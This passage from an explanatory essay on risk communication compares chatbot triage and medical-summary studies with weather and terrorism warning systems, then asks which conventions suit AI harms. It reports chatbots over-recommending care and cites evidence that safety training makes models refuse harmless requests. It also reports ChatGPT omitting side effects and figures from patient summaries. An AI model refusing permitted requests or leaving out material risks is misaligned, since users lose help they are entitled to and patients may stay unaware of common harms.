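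Without special instructions, the models gave the right advice in 55% of the self-care cases and 73% of the urgent ones. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, accuracy fell to 45% on self-care cases and rose only to 76% on urgent ones. When the models got self-care cases wrong, they mostly recommended an appointment. With the instruction, their most common error in urgent cases was recommending a non-urgent appointment.

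The averages hide large differences between models. In the table below, "unnecessary care" means a model recommended seeing a professional when it should have suggested self-care or asked a question, and "missed care" means it didn't recommend seeing a professional when it should have. Each cell shows the rate without the instruction, then with it.

| Model | Unnecessary care | Missed care | Urgent case not treated as urgent |
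|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43% → 57% | 23% → 5% | 16% → 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34% → 48% | 29% → 5% | 20% → 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% → 35% | 6% → 18% | 16% → 24% |
| Gemini Pro | 7% → 15% | 79% → 64% | 45% → 37% |

An instruction to "be safe" made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 more cautious and Claude Haiku 4.5 less cautious. In all four models, one kind of error fell while the other rose. So such an instruction can't be relied on to make a chatbot safer overall.

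The figures for unnecessary care overstate how often models alarm users too much, because in 74 of the 123 cases behind them, the right response was to ask the user a question. A model that recommended a doctor too early in such a case wasn't necessarily wrong about the danger. Hua and colleagues also limited replies to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. This may have affected 14% of the replies written without the instruction, so a model that puts its advice last could look worse than it is.

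*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found lower and more even error rates for respiratory complaints. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4.7% of its answers and too much in 5.3%. The figures for Grok 4.1 were 13.3% and 7.3%. But both models recommended too little care more often in high-risk cases, at 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 and 22% for Grok 4.1.

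Older chatbots seem to have alarmed users too little, whereas most current ones alarm them too much. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (Fraser, Crossland and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 37 emergency department patients. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 41% of them and was never too cautious, while ChatGPT 4.0 was unsafe for 22% and too cautious for 3%. Emergency department patients are sicker than most people who ask a chatbot for advice, so the chatbots had less room to be too cautious. Newer models are probably more cautious, but this comparison can't show by how much.

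### What AI-written risk summaries leave out

Doctors also use chatbots to write explanations of risk for patients, and these can alarm patients too little if the chatbot leaves something out. *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries* (Ahamed, Ash and Matthews, Clarkson University and Yale) tested for such omissions with six procedures, including chemotherapy, mammography and liver biopsy. For each procedure, the researchers gave ChatGPT an article for patients from Harvard Health Publishing and a research paper, then asked for a simple explanation of the risks. They checked the explanations for 50 items that only the research papers contained, such as percentages and further side effects.

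None of the 50 items appeared, although ChatGPT had both documents. Thirteen of the items were side effects. For chemotherapy, the paper reported dry mouth in 74% of patients and memory impairment in 14%. When the researchers named both files in the prompt and allowed ChatGPT to use details from the paper, 47 of the 50 items appeared, including all 13 side effects. The researchers report the same pattern for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

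ChatGPT also removed the numbers when the research paper was its only source. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients and fatigue in 90%, which became "may feel very tired or weak" in ChatGPT's summary for patients. A patient who reads "may" as most people read "possible" would put the likelihood at about 43%, less than half of either reported figure. Here the vague word alarms patients too little, whereas "common" on a leaflet usually alarms them too much.

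The study is small. Ahamed and colleagues ran each condition once per procedure and model, and a second person checked the coding only for chemotherapy. They did not test whether patients understood the fuller summaries better, or whether doctors thought them accurate. Some omissions may be reasonable, since a percentage from one group of patients may not apply to another. But that is very unlikely to explain ChatGPT's omissions, because it used almost everything once the prompt mentioned the paper. A doctor who uploads a study and assumes that the summary draws on it could leave a patient unaware of a side effect that most people get.

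### What users do with a hedged answer

The usefulness of a warning or a hedge depends on what the user does next. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they had followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

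Users can also mistake irrelevant features of an answer, such as its length, for signs of reliability. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

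In the study by Reis and colleagues, Grok 3's answers averaged 785 words and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 215. If the finding about length also holds for medical advice, users might trust Grok 3 more for no good reason. A long list of warnings could also make an answer seem thorough without making it more accurate.

Together, the two experiments suggest that hedging helps only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Fifteen chatbots reported high confidence in nearly all their psychiatric judgements, which does little to show users which judgements are likely to be wrong. A disclaimer on every answer would have the same problem. Evidence on disclaimers is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had little effect on users, and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a professional.

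Good advice from a chatbot doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Ahamed and colleagues cite a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which people who used language models for medical decisions did no better than people who used Google. The triage tests above measure what chatbots recommend, and users' own decisions may be worse.

### Do the errors run one way?

Emergencies are the top level of a triage scale, so a chatbot can only underrate them, and it can only overrate cases at the lowest level, home care. A chatbot that picked one of four levels at random would underrate 75% of emergencies and overrate 75% of home-care cases without being biased in either direction. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show whether a system tends to alarm users too much or too little. Errors at the intermediate levels are more informative because they can go either way.

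In the psychiatric test, every error at the intermediate levels overstated the urgency, which is clear evidence of a lean towards caution. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, got most intermediate cases right, and when doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, it chose the less urgent one 61% of the time. Its errors look more like a tendency to choose levels near the middle of the scale, which would overstate minor complaints and understate emergencies. The two studies used different illnesses and prompts, so the chatbots may not be the reason the results differ.

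Some warnings don't match the seriousness of the case. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a suicide helpline. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that described only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. Those results had no bearing on the danger he was in. Making the system more cautious in general might not fix a warning this unpredictable.

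Weilnhammer and colleagues suspect that safety training contributes to the excess, and cite evidence that it can make models refuse harmless requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. A refusal can alarm a user more than a cautious answer, because she may infer that she asked about something dangerous. It also doesn't give her the likelihood she asked for.

Too much caution about minor complaints matters partly because minor complaints are so common. About a quarter of the psychiatric test cases were emergencies, but far fewer of a chatbot's real users would have one. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 980 need only routine care and 20 have an emergency. At the error rates in the psychiatric test, the chatbot would underrate about one emergency and send about 527 people for care sooner than they needed it. If an unneeded early visit counts as 5 units of harm and a missed emergency as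 1,000, the unneeded visits do more harm in total, about 2,600 units compared with about 1,100. If a missed emergency counts as 10,000 units, the caution prevents far more harm than it causes. The numbers of users and the units of harm are invented, but the example shows that even strong caution can be justified.

The chatbots that missed fewer psychiatric emergencies also tended to overrate more of the other cases, but this trade-off isn't fixed. The chatbots ranked the cases in roughly the right order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues relabelled each chatbot's answers using a rule fitted to its past errors, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. The researchers tested the rules on new messages about the same cases, so it isn't yet clear whether the improvement would carry over to new patients.

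## How do weather services turn forecasts into levels of warning?

Weather services, like doctors doing triage, have to combine how likely a harm is and how bad it would be into a single level that guides how people respond. They have done this publicly for decades, and people can usually see within a day or two whether the predicted weather arrived.

### From rainfall to a colour

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology work through a full example in which an imaginary service warns Sydney about heavy rain.

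A weather service first defines an event, a place and a period, such as more than 100 mm of rain in Sydney within 24 hours. It also defines two worse events, such as more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm. A forecaster then gives each event a probability, often using an ensemble, a set of runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions. If 33 of 50 runs produce more than 100 mm, the probability is roughly 66%.

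The forecaster uses fixed bands to turn each probability into a word. "Unlikely" is below 10%, "possible" is 10% to 40%, "likely" is 40% to 70%, and "very likely" is above 70%. She then marks the word for each amount of rain on a risk matrix, a grid with a colour for every combination of likelihood and severity. The service issues the highest colour she has marked. In the example, more than 100 mm of rain is "likely" at 66%, so the service issues an orange warning.

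The last step is advice. Australia's public warning system matches each level to the action people should take.

Two forecasters who agree on the probabilities must issue the same colour of warning under these rules. Taggart and Wilke point out that they could issue different colours when a service describes its categories only in general terms, as many do.

### Warning of impacts

A warning threshold in millimetres of rain is easy to define, but 100 mm does far more damage in some places than in others. Many services have therefore moved to impact-based warning, in which the level depends on the expected harm to people and property. The UK's national weather service, the Met Office (2026), switched from weather thresholds to impacts in 2011, as its *How are weather warnings categorised?* explains. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, endorsed the approach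 in guidelines in 2015.

The Czech service made the same change on 1 July 2026, according to ČT24's *Meteorologové překopali systém výstrah* (2026). A temperature above 31 °C used to bring only a yellow warning, but a humid day at that temperature can now bring an orange or red one. A meteorologist told ČT24 that snow in the Šumava mountains on a Sunday would affect people much less than the same snowfall in Prague on a Monday morning.

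Impact-based warnings seem to improve understanding more than they change behaviour. Sally Potter and colleagues (2018) showed New Zealanders hypothetical storm warnings. Those who read about the storm's impacts were more concerned and understood them better, but were hardly more likely to say they would protect themselves.

### The UK matrix

The Met Office and the UK's flood agencies all use a four-by-four matrix of likelihood and impact. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* gives the colour of every cell for floods in England and Wales, as of April 2026:

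| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ("expected") | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium ("probable") | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low ("possible") | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low ("possible but not expected") | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The likelihood words here have no published numbers, and readers disagree most about what "possible" means. The Flood Forecasting Centre reserves "possible but not expected" for a very low likelihood in its own list, but elsewhere in the same guide it uses the phrase for a low likelihood of severe flooding, which is one colour higher.

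The agencies also used and explained their matrices differently. Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026) write in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that recent storms such as Storm Bert showed how much consistent messages matter. In October 2026 the Met Office, the Flood Forecasting Centre and the UK's four hydrological agencies introduced a common matrix. Its impact levels are minor, moderate, significant and extreme. The Met Office describes the change to its own matrix as slight.

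### One storm, step by step

Storm Austen reached the UK that same month. The Met Office's *Amber warning issued as Storm Austen approaches* gave the hazard as wind and the area as Cornwall, the Isles of Scilly and parts of west Devon. The warning was first set for 3am to 10am on a Friday, according to LBC's *Amber weather warning issued as Storm Austen approaches* (2026), and the Met Office later moved the start to 1am. Forecasters expected gusts of 60 to 70 mph, and up to 80 mph in exposed places.

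LBC's *Amber weather warning in place as 'damaging' winds strike Britain* (2026) quotes a forecast that gave likelihoods in words. Flying debris was "likely", the storm would "probably" damage some buildings, for example by blowing off tiles, and there was "a good chance" of power cuts. Readers could not tell whether "a good chance" was more or less likely than "probably".

The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* lists danger to life from flying debris and slates dislodged from roofs under "significant". Roofs blown off and widespread structural damage would be "extreme". Austen's expected effects fit the "significant" column, and a probable significant impact is amber in the flood matrix above, so the colour is as expected.

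The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* advises people under an amber warning to think about changing their plans and to protect themselves and their property. For Storm Austen, the RNLI, a lifeboat charity, also told people to stay a safe distance from the water.

A wider yellow warning covered the surrounding area. The deputy chief forecaster said that the storm's exact track was still uncertain, but that "increasing confidence" in disruptive winds in the south-west had led to the amber warning. He seems to have meant that such winds had become more likely there. As more model runs show a similar track, confidence in the forecast grows, and the estimated likelihood of harm often rises for places on that track and falls for places off it.

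### What yellow can mean

A storm that is 80% likely to delay trains and one with a 10% chance of tearing off roofs could both get a yellow warning. The Met Office says that many yellow warnings are for moderate impacts that are highly likely, while others are for much worse impacts that are much less certain. The flood matrix has yellow cells for a probable minor flood, a possible significant flood and an unlikely severe flood.

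These situations call for different precautions, but people can't tell from the colour which storm is coming. A commuter can deal with the first storm by leaving home early. For the second, someone in a mobile home might want to sleep elsewhere, if the trouble and expense are small enough compared with the possible loss.

The Met Office therefore advises people to open the warning's further details and check which box of the matrix is ticked. This is sound advice, but it only helps people who follow it, and in the US intelligence experiment described earlier, fewer than half of readers clicked on a table of definitions.

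Weather services can rank the same risks differently. Met Éireann's new Irish flood forecast uses the categories normal, elevated, high and extremely high, according to The Journal's *What is the flood risk in your area?* "High" means that flooding of some properties is likely, and "extremely high" means that severe flooding is possible. A severe flood that is possible but not likely therefore gets the top category in Ireland, whereas it was amber in the UK flood matrix, or yellow if its likelihood was very low. Both rankings are reasonable, since they reflect different judgements about how much weight to give severity.

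Some matrices, however, mistakenly give the more dangerous of two forecasts the lower warning level. Taggart and Wilke imagine a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. Each chance is below their 10% threshold for "possible", so a matrix that treats the three categories separately gives no warning. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse gets a yellow warning, even though the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke propose defining the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", as in the Sydney example.

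They also object to yellow cells in the bottom row of the UK matrix. Severe weather always has some tiny likelihood, so a literal reading would put the country under a permanent yellow warning. They acknowledge that this doesn't happen, because forecasters wait for a real sign of danger.

Flood forecasts can also cause too much alarm when readers mistake the worst case for the most likely outcome, even if the forecasters are right about everything. The Flood Forecasting Centre describes a "reasonable worst case" and says that floods will often be less severe than it forecasts.

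### American watches, warnings and advisories

The US National Weather Service uses words instead of the UK's colours. It issues a watch when dangerous weather is possible but its timing or location is still uncertain, and a warning when the weather is imminent, very likely or already happening. It issues an advisory when the weather is about as certain as it would be for a warning but less serious.

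A warning means a hazard is more certain than under a watch and more severe than under an advisory. Watches and advisories have no general order of seriousness, so the terms don't form a single scale.

People seem to understand the difference between a watch and a warning fairly well. David Schultz and colleagues (2010) surveyed 519 people living on floodplains in Austin, Texas, and about 90% knew that a tornado warning meant a more serious and more likely event than a tornado watch. Knowing the difference is easier than knowing what to do about each, and people in Texas probably hear both terms more often than most Americans do.

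The Storm Prediction Center, part of the same service, rates the risk of severe thunderstorms as marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate or high. The ratings depend on the probability of a tornado, damaging wind or large hail within 25 miles of a point. For years after the centre added "marginal" and "enhanced" in 2014, a 2% chance of a tornado was enough for "marginal", 5% for "slight" and 30% for at least "moderate".

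In *Colorful Language* (2021), Sean Ernst and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults to rank the five words by risk and, separately, the five colours on the centre's maps. People ranked the colours much as the centre does, but switched several of the words. That isn't surprising, since ordinary English doesn't rank a "moderate" risk above an "enhanced" one. People who were better with numbers made fewer mistakes, although the task contained no numbers.

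In 2021 the National Weather Service announced that it would replace the term "advisory", which its research had found confusing, with plain-language headlines, but keep "watch" and "warning". It planned to make the change no earlier than 2024, and had not done so by early 2025. It has made smaller changes, such as replacing the wind chill advisory with a "cold weather advisory" in October 2024 and renaming "excessive heat" warnings "extreme heat" warnings in March 2025.

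### "A 30% chance of rain"

Replacing the words with percentages doesn't remove all the confusion. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast meant. They could choose rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last one. When conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

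About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the correct answer, compared with only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common answer in each of those four cities was "30% of the time". People there most often picked the correct answer as the least appropriate one, and one respondent in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class. Forecasters say "30%" without saying what it is a percentage of, so people supply something themselves. The wording of the answer options may have added to the errors, since someone who understood the forecast might still have rejected the odd phrase "30% of the days like tomorrow." But some people also misunderstood the forecast when explaining it in their own words, saying that three in ten meteorologists expected rain or that 30 of 100 clouds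 would be black.

Experience with rain probabilities only slightly improved people's understanding of them. The Netherlands had published them since 1975, but the Dutch weather institute's website explained them with a table that confused the chance of rain with the share of the country that would get it.

Even official definitions of the "chance of rain" can differ. The US definition is the chance of rain at any given point in the area, while the website of Sirmione, an Italian lake town, described it as the chance of rain somewhere in the region. If showers are certain to form but will wet only 30% of the region, the first definition can give 30% and the second gives 100%. Interpreting a 30% chance of rain as rain over 30% of the region is also partly right. If every place has a 30% chance of rain, the wet share of the region will average 30% over many such days, though tomorrow it could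 be anything from none to all.

For rain, the misunderstanding barely affected what people said they would do. On average, those who chose "days" would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, those who chose "time" at 54%, and those who chose "region" at 51%. This kind of misunderstanding can matter much more in medicine. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem, and many thought they would have one in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem. When he put it that way, patients seemed less anxious.

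### Counting hits and false alarms

A service checks its warnings by counting how often the weather followed. One of the first such counts came from John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who forecast tornadoes in the spring of 1884:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct |

Finley said his tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate, because 2,708 of 2,803 were right. A critic soon pointed out that he would have scored 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado. When an event is rare, correct forecasts that it won't happen make up most of the accuracy score, so forecasters use measures that leave them out.

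The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster warned of:

hits / (hits + misses) = 28/51, or 55%.

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed:

false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 72/100, or 72%.

Improving the hit rate often worsens the false alarm ratio. If Finley had warned more readily, issuing 200 tornado forecasts and correctly predicting 40 of the 51 tornadoes, his hit rate would have risen to 78%, but his false alarm ratio would have risen to 80%.

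Warnings that are mostly false alarms can be worth issuing if the precaution is easy enough to take, so a high false alarm ratio doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad.

A false alarm ratio for all yellow warnings together would mean very little. If a perfectly calibrated service issued 50 yellow warnings of moderate impacts at 80% likelihood and 50 of severe impacts at 10%, the ratio would be 20% for the first kind and 90% for the second. The combined ratio of 55% describes neither kind, and a service could lower it just by issuing fewer warnings of severe impacts.

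Impact-based warnings are also harder to check, because someone has to decide whether the impacts happened. According to Taggart and Wilke, the Met Office reviews its warnings by judgement, but as of 2021 it was not verifying them objectively, and a more recent attempt to do so ran into difficulties.

Storm Austen shows why it is hard to judge whether a warning was right. LBC's *Fresh weather warnings as more strong winds and heavy rain* (2026) reports that power cuts hit 838,700 properties during Austen and Storm Boelo, which followed within days. The combined total doesn't show how many lost power inside Austen's amber area. Falling trees killed two men that Sunday, one in north London, and an evaluator would have to decide whether a single tree is enough to count as "danger to life" in the impact table. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because fewer people are hurt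 if they stay at home.

Taggart and Wilke avoid some of these problems by using measurable thresholds, such as 100 mm of rain. Under their scoring method, forecasters can expect their best score when they mark the matrix according to the probabilities they actually believe. By contrast, a service judged only on its hit rate could do well by warning every day. The method can also work with impacts, but only where someone has defined and recorded them. Lattimore and colleagues describe a UK trial that feeds ensemble rain forecasts into flood models, so that the likelihood depends less on an individual forecaster's judgement.

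### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But they didn't study people's decisions, so they couldn't show that people had died because they ignored a warning. These areas may also be dangerous in ways that the analysis missed.

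Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in US counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action after a tornado warning. But people's estimates of the ratio didn't match the actual one. If they don't notice that their county has more false alarms, it is hard to see how those alarms could have made them cynical about warnings.

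JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) then surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. A county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict what people believed about false alarms or whether they said they would take shelter. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would protect themselves. These answers are self-reported, which may be why they differ from the casualty figures. False alarms probably do some harm, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate or show that people stop listening to warnings after a few false alarms.

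Experiencing severe weather may also lead people to take warnings more seriously. The Met Office's *Young people most likely to act on weather warnings after record summer* reports that, after the hot summer of 2026, 44% of 18- to 24-year-olds said they now took weather warnings more seriously, compared with 21% of people aged 55 and over. These figures are again self-reported, and they concern heat, which everyone would have noticed.

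Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if they froze. A decision aid advised them when to salt. When its advice produced more false alarms, people followed it less and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms brought no significant improvement, but adding the probability of freezing led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

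In an earlier version of the task, from 2012, Joslyn and LeClerc found that people also trusted a forecast more when it included the probability, and that forecast errors then discouraged them less from acting. Advice alone didn't improve decisions. People did best with both the advice and the probability, perhaps because a person told "30%" has less reason to feel misled when the road stays dry. The stakes were small and the nights were hypothetical, so the result may not carry over to a family deciding whether to shelter from a tornado.

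## Which weather-warning conventions fail for open-ended AI harms?

A weather service can summarise a forecast as a single colour because weather has features that many AI harms lack. A storm is a definite event with a place and a time. Forecasters know which past days to compare it with, have records of thousands of them, and find out within a day or two whether they were right. The warning doesn't change the storm's course. One recognised service issues the warning, and people broadly know how to respond, for example by staying indoors or keeping away from the sea.

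A harm is open-ended when nobody has defined in advance what counts as the event, when it would have to happen, whom it would affect or how to measure the damage. A user who is growing too attached to a chatbot may face such a harm. An amber warning about it would look like a storm warning but would lack the definitions that a storm warning relies on.

### What breaks when a condition is missing

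Without a bounded event, the likelihood depends on where someone draws the line. Suppose a company follows 1,000 regular users of a chatbot for six months. If dependence means using the chatbot for more than two hours a day, 120 of them might qualify. If it means missing work or dropping friends because of it, perhaps 8 would. The likelihood is then 12% or 0.8%, for the same people behaving in the same way. (The numbers are invented.)

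A percentage also needs a reference class, and some harms don't have one yet. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI harms into those that have occurred and those that are probable, implied or speculative. It classes an accidental launch of American nuclear weapons by an AI system as speculative because no AI system controls those weapons. Nobody is currently exposed to that harm, so there is no group in which to count it. CSET calls a harm "probable" when a deployed system has a known weakness that could soon hurt someone, but it sets no minimum likelihood for the label.

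Even with a clear reference class, a forecaster needs many past cases. If a harm has never happened in n cases, its likelihood could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval). So 300 uneventful cases are compatible with a likelihood of 1%, and showing that a harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uneventful cases. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that there is too little data to put probabilities on many AI risks, and propose ranking harms by severity instead. A ranking can help a regulator decide what to tackle first, but a user can't compare a rank with her warning threshold, which is a ratio of two amounts.

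Forecasters who see the outcome quickly can correct themselves, and the public can tell a careful service from one that warns too often. If outcomes can't be checked quickly, an AI system could call everything "high risk" for years and nobody could show that it was wrong.

A weather warning also doesn't change what the storm does. Yim (2004) warned in *Homeland Security*, testimony to Congress from its audit office, that specific terrorism alerts may lead terrorists to change their tactics or targets. A storm warning is useful because it gives a place and time, but those details in a terrorism alert can help an attacker pick different ones.

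If several issuers rate the same hazard, people can choose the rating they like best. Chatbots already differ widely in how readily they send users to a doctor, so "low risk" from one may not mean the same as "low risk" from another. A warning also doesn't help much if there is no standard precaution to take. Schneier (2009), in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, calls an alert ineffective if it gives people a vague dread and nothing to do.

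### A colour code for terrorism

Schneier was writing about a system that met almost none of these conditions. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) created five levels of terrorism alert, partly to establish "a common vocabulary". They ran from green ("low") through blue ("guarded"), yellow ("elevated") and orange ("high") to red ("severe").

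The definitions were close to circular. Orange was for a "high risk" of attack and red for a "severe risk", and risk included the probability of an attack and its gravity. Officials were to choose a level by "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation", considering how credible, corroborated, specific and grave a threat was. According to the directive, an attack could happen at any level, so no outcome could prove a level wrong. The protective measures it listed, such as restricting access to a building at orange, were for government agencies, and ordinary citizens could not act on them.

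Within weeks, the American Psychological Association objected that people interpret "low", "high" and "severe" differently, and suggested separating probability from consequence, according to *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen's study of why the system failed. They also note that a US plan from January 2001 had described the kind of intelligence that would trigger each alert level. So officials could have given the levels checkable criteria even if they couldn't estimate probabilities.

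In polls from 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current terror alert level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of it. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones.

The levels also moved for reasons unrelated to any threat. According to Shapiro and Cohen, the government lowered the level from orange to yellow in February 2003 so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without reaching red. Officials gave other reasons at the time. In July 2005, after the London bombings, the government raised the level for public transport while stating that it had no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. Its 2003 guidelines required credible and detailed evidence of an imminent attack.

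By August 2004, 40% of Americans suspected that increases in the national threat level were wholly or partly political. Officials couldn't refute this because they had no record of hits and false alarms. *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* (Congressional Research Service, 2005) linked the loss of confidence to inconsistent messages and an apparent lack of coordination.

The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the findings of an official task force that reviewed the system that year. The task force found that the system had communicated poorly with the public but had worked "reasonably well" for institutions such as the police and fire services. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but all agreed that the system needed substantial reform if the colours stayed. They wanted alerts for particular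 regions or industries, steps the public could take, and an explanation afterwards of what had happened to the threat. According to the executive summary, which Security Debrief reposted, they also found that levels went up more easily than they came down. They proposed that a raised level lapse after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.

When the government replaced the system in April 2011, the levels hadn't changed for nearly five years. Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told reporters that the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics", as The Washington Times (2011) reported. The new alerts still had a level, either "elevated" or "imminent", but it was only a small part of the message. Each alert would also summarise the threat, explain what the authorities were doing, advise people how to protect themselves and give an end date,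 according to the Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011).

Distrust of the government also contributed to the old system's failure, so the failure isn't clear evidence against levels without probabilities. Shapiro and Cohen think levels could work if the government negotiated the measures for each one in advance with those who had to carry them out. The task force's finding about institutions partly supports this. The police saw the same undefined colours as everyone else, but many forces had a plan for each colour. Stating probabilities alone might not have saved the system. Australia's alert levels referred only to the probability of an attack, and critics there also found them too general.

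The replacement system had never issued an alert by May 2015, when Grossman (2015) finished a thesis on the two systems. Requiring every alert to describe a specific or credible threat leaves the authorities no way to express a vague worry, and in December 2015 the department also began issuing less urgent bulletins.

### Four AI harms against the list

Some harms that an AI system might have to warn about are much more like a storm than others. The entries below are judgements, and a few could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

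| Condition | Drug side effect | Agent about to delete files | Growing dependence on a chatbot | Misuse of information by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded event | Yes | Yes | No agreed starting point | Partly: an attack is an event, but its kind and date are open |
| Known reference class | Yes | Partly: similar deletions | Depends on the definition | Weak: the askers' intentions are unknown |
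| Many past cases | Yes, except for very rare effects | Yes, if someone keeps records | Few that are comparable | Very few |
| Prompt verification | Days to months | Deletion at once, regret perhaps much later | Months or years, and open to dispute | Seldom, perhaps never |
| Hazard doesn't react | Mostly | Partly: the agent can change its plan | No | No |
| One recognised issuer | Yes, for the leaflet | No | No | No |
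| Standard action | Yes: ask a pharmacist | Yes: keep a copy | None agreed | None for the user |

Warning about a drug side effect is similar to warning about weather, but the outcome is harder to check. If a user taking a blood thinner adds a second medicine and has a stomach bleed, nobody may be able to tell whether the second medicine caused it, since some people bleed without it. Researchers can check the stated likelihood only by comparing groups of people who do and don't add the second medicine. A warning can also slightly raise the risk it describes, since expecting nausea makes some people feel sick.

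The deletion is less like weather, but it may be the easiest of the four to handle. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's computer, is about to delete 400 files. It may have no good estimate of how likely the user is to need one of them. If keeping a copy is 1 unit of bother for her and losing a needed file is 5,000 units, her warning threshold is 0.02%. Likelihoods of 1% and 20% are both well above that, so the agent should keep a copy in either case, and a very rough estimate is enough.

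Keeping a copy also makes it possible to verify the agent's likelihoods. If the agent moves the files to a folder for 30 days, its developer can count how often users restore something and compare the likelihoods with that count. The count would miss anyone who noticed the loss after 30 days, but a warning that stopped the deletion would give the developer no count.

For emotional dependence, a company could define a bounded event, such as a user cancelling plans with friends three times in a month to talk to the chatbot. It could then estimate the likelihood of that event and check the estimate. But this definition would miss users who have no friends to cancel on, and they may be in the most trouble. CSET notes that psychological harm may not be directly observable, so any such definition will probably measure a proxy for the harm. It is also unclear what to advise, because giving up the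 chatbot might leave a lonely user much worse off this week but better off in a year.

Misuse by someone else fails almost every condition, and here a rough estimate of the likelihood isn't enough. Suppose refusing a question does 1 unit of harm to an honest user, while misuse would do 10 million. If a refusal always prevented the misuse, the system should refuse whenever the likelihood of misuse was above 1 in 10 million. If nine in ten attackers could find the information elsewhere, the threshold would rise to 1 in a million. To show that the likelihood was below even this higher threshold, someone would have to trace what happened after about 3 million such questions and find no misuse.

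When a user is planning an attack, a warning would also reach the wrong person, because the attacker already knows what he intends and his victims aren't in the conversation. A risk level can still help the system decide whether to answer.

### Three problems that forecasters don't have

A weather service warns everyone in an area about the same storm, but a chatbot advises one person, whose risk may depend on facts she hasn't mentioned. Suppose the likelihood of a stomach bleed is 1% for people who have never had an ulcer and 12% for those who have, and that one in ten users who ask has had an ulcer. The average is 2.1%, just above the 2% threshold from the earlier example, so without more information about the user, a chatbot should advise everyone who asks to change painkillers.

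If every user changes, each loses 20 units. If the chatbot first asks about ulcers, only one user in ten needs to change, and the average loss falls to 11 units, with 2 from changing and 9 from bleeds among the users who don't change. An answer of "2.1%" would be calibrated across all users but wrong for each of them. The chatbot can ask about ulcers first or, if the user doesn't want to answer, give the risks both with and without ulcers.

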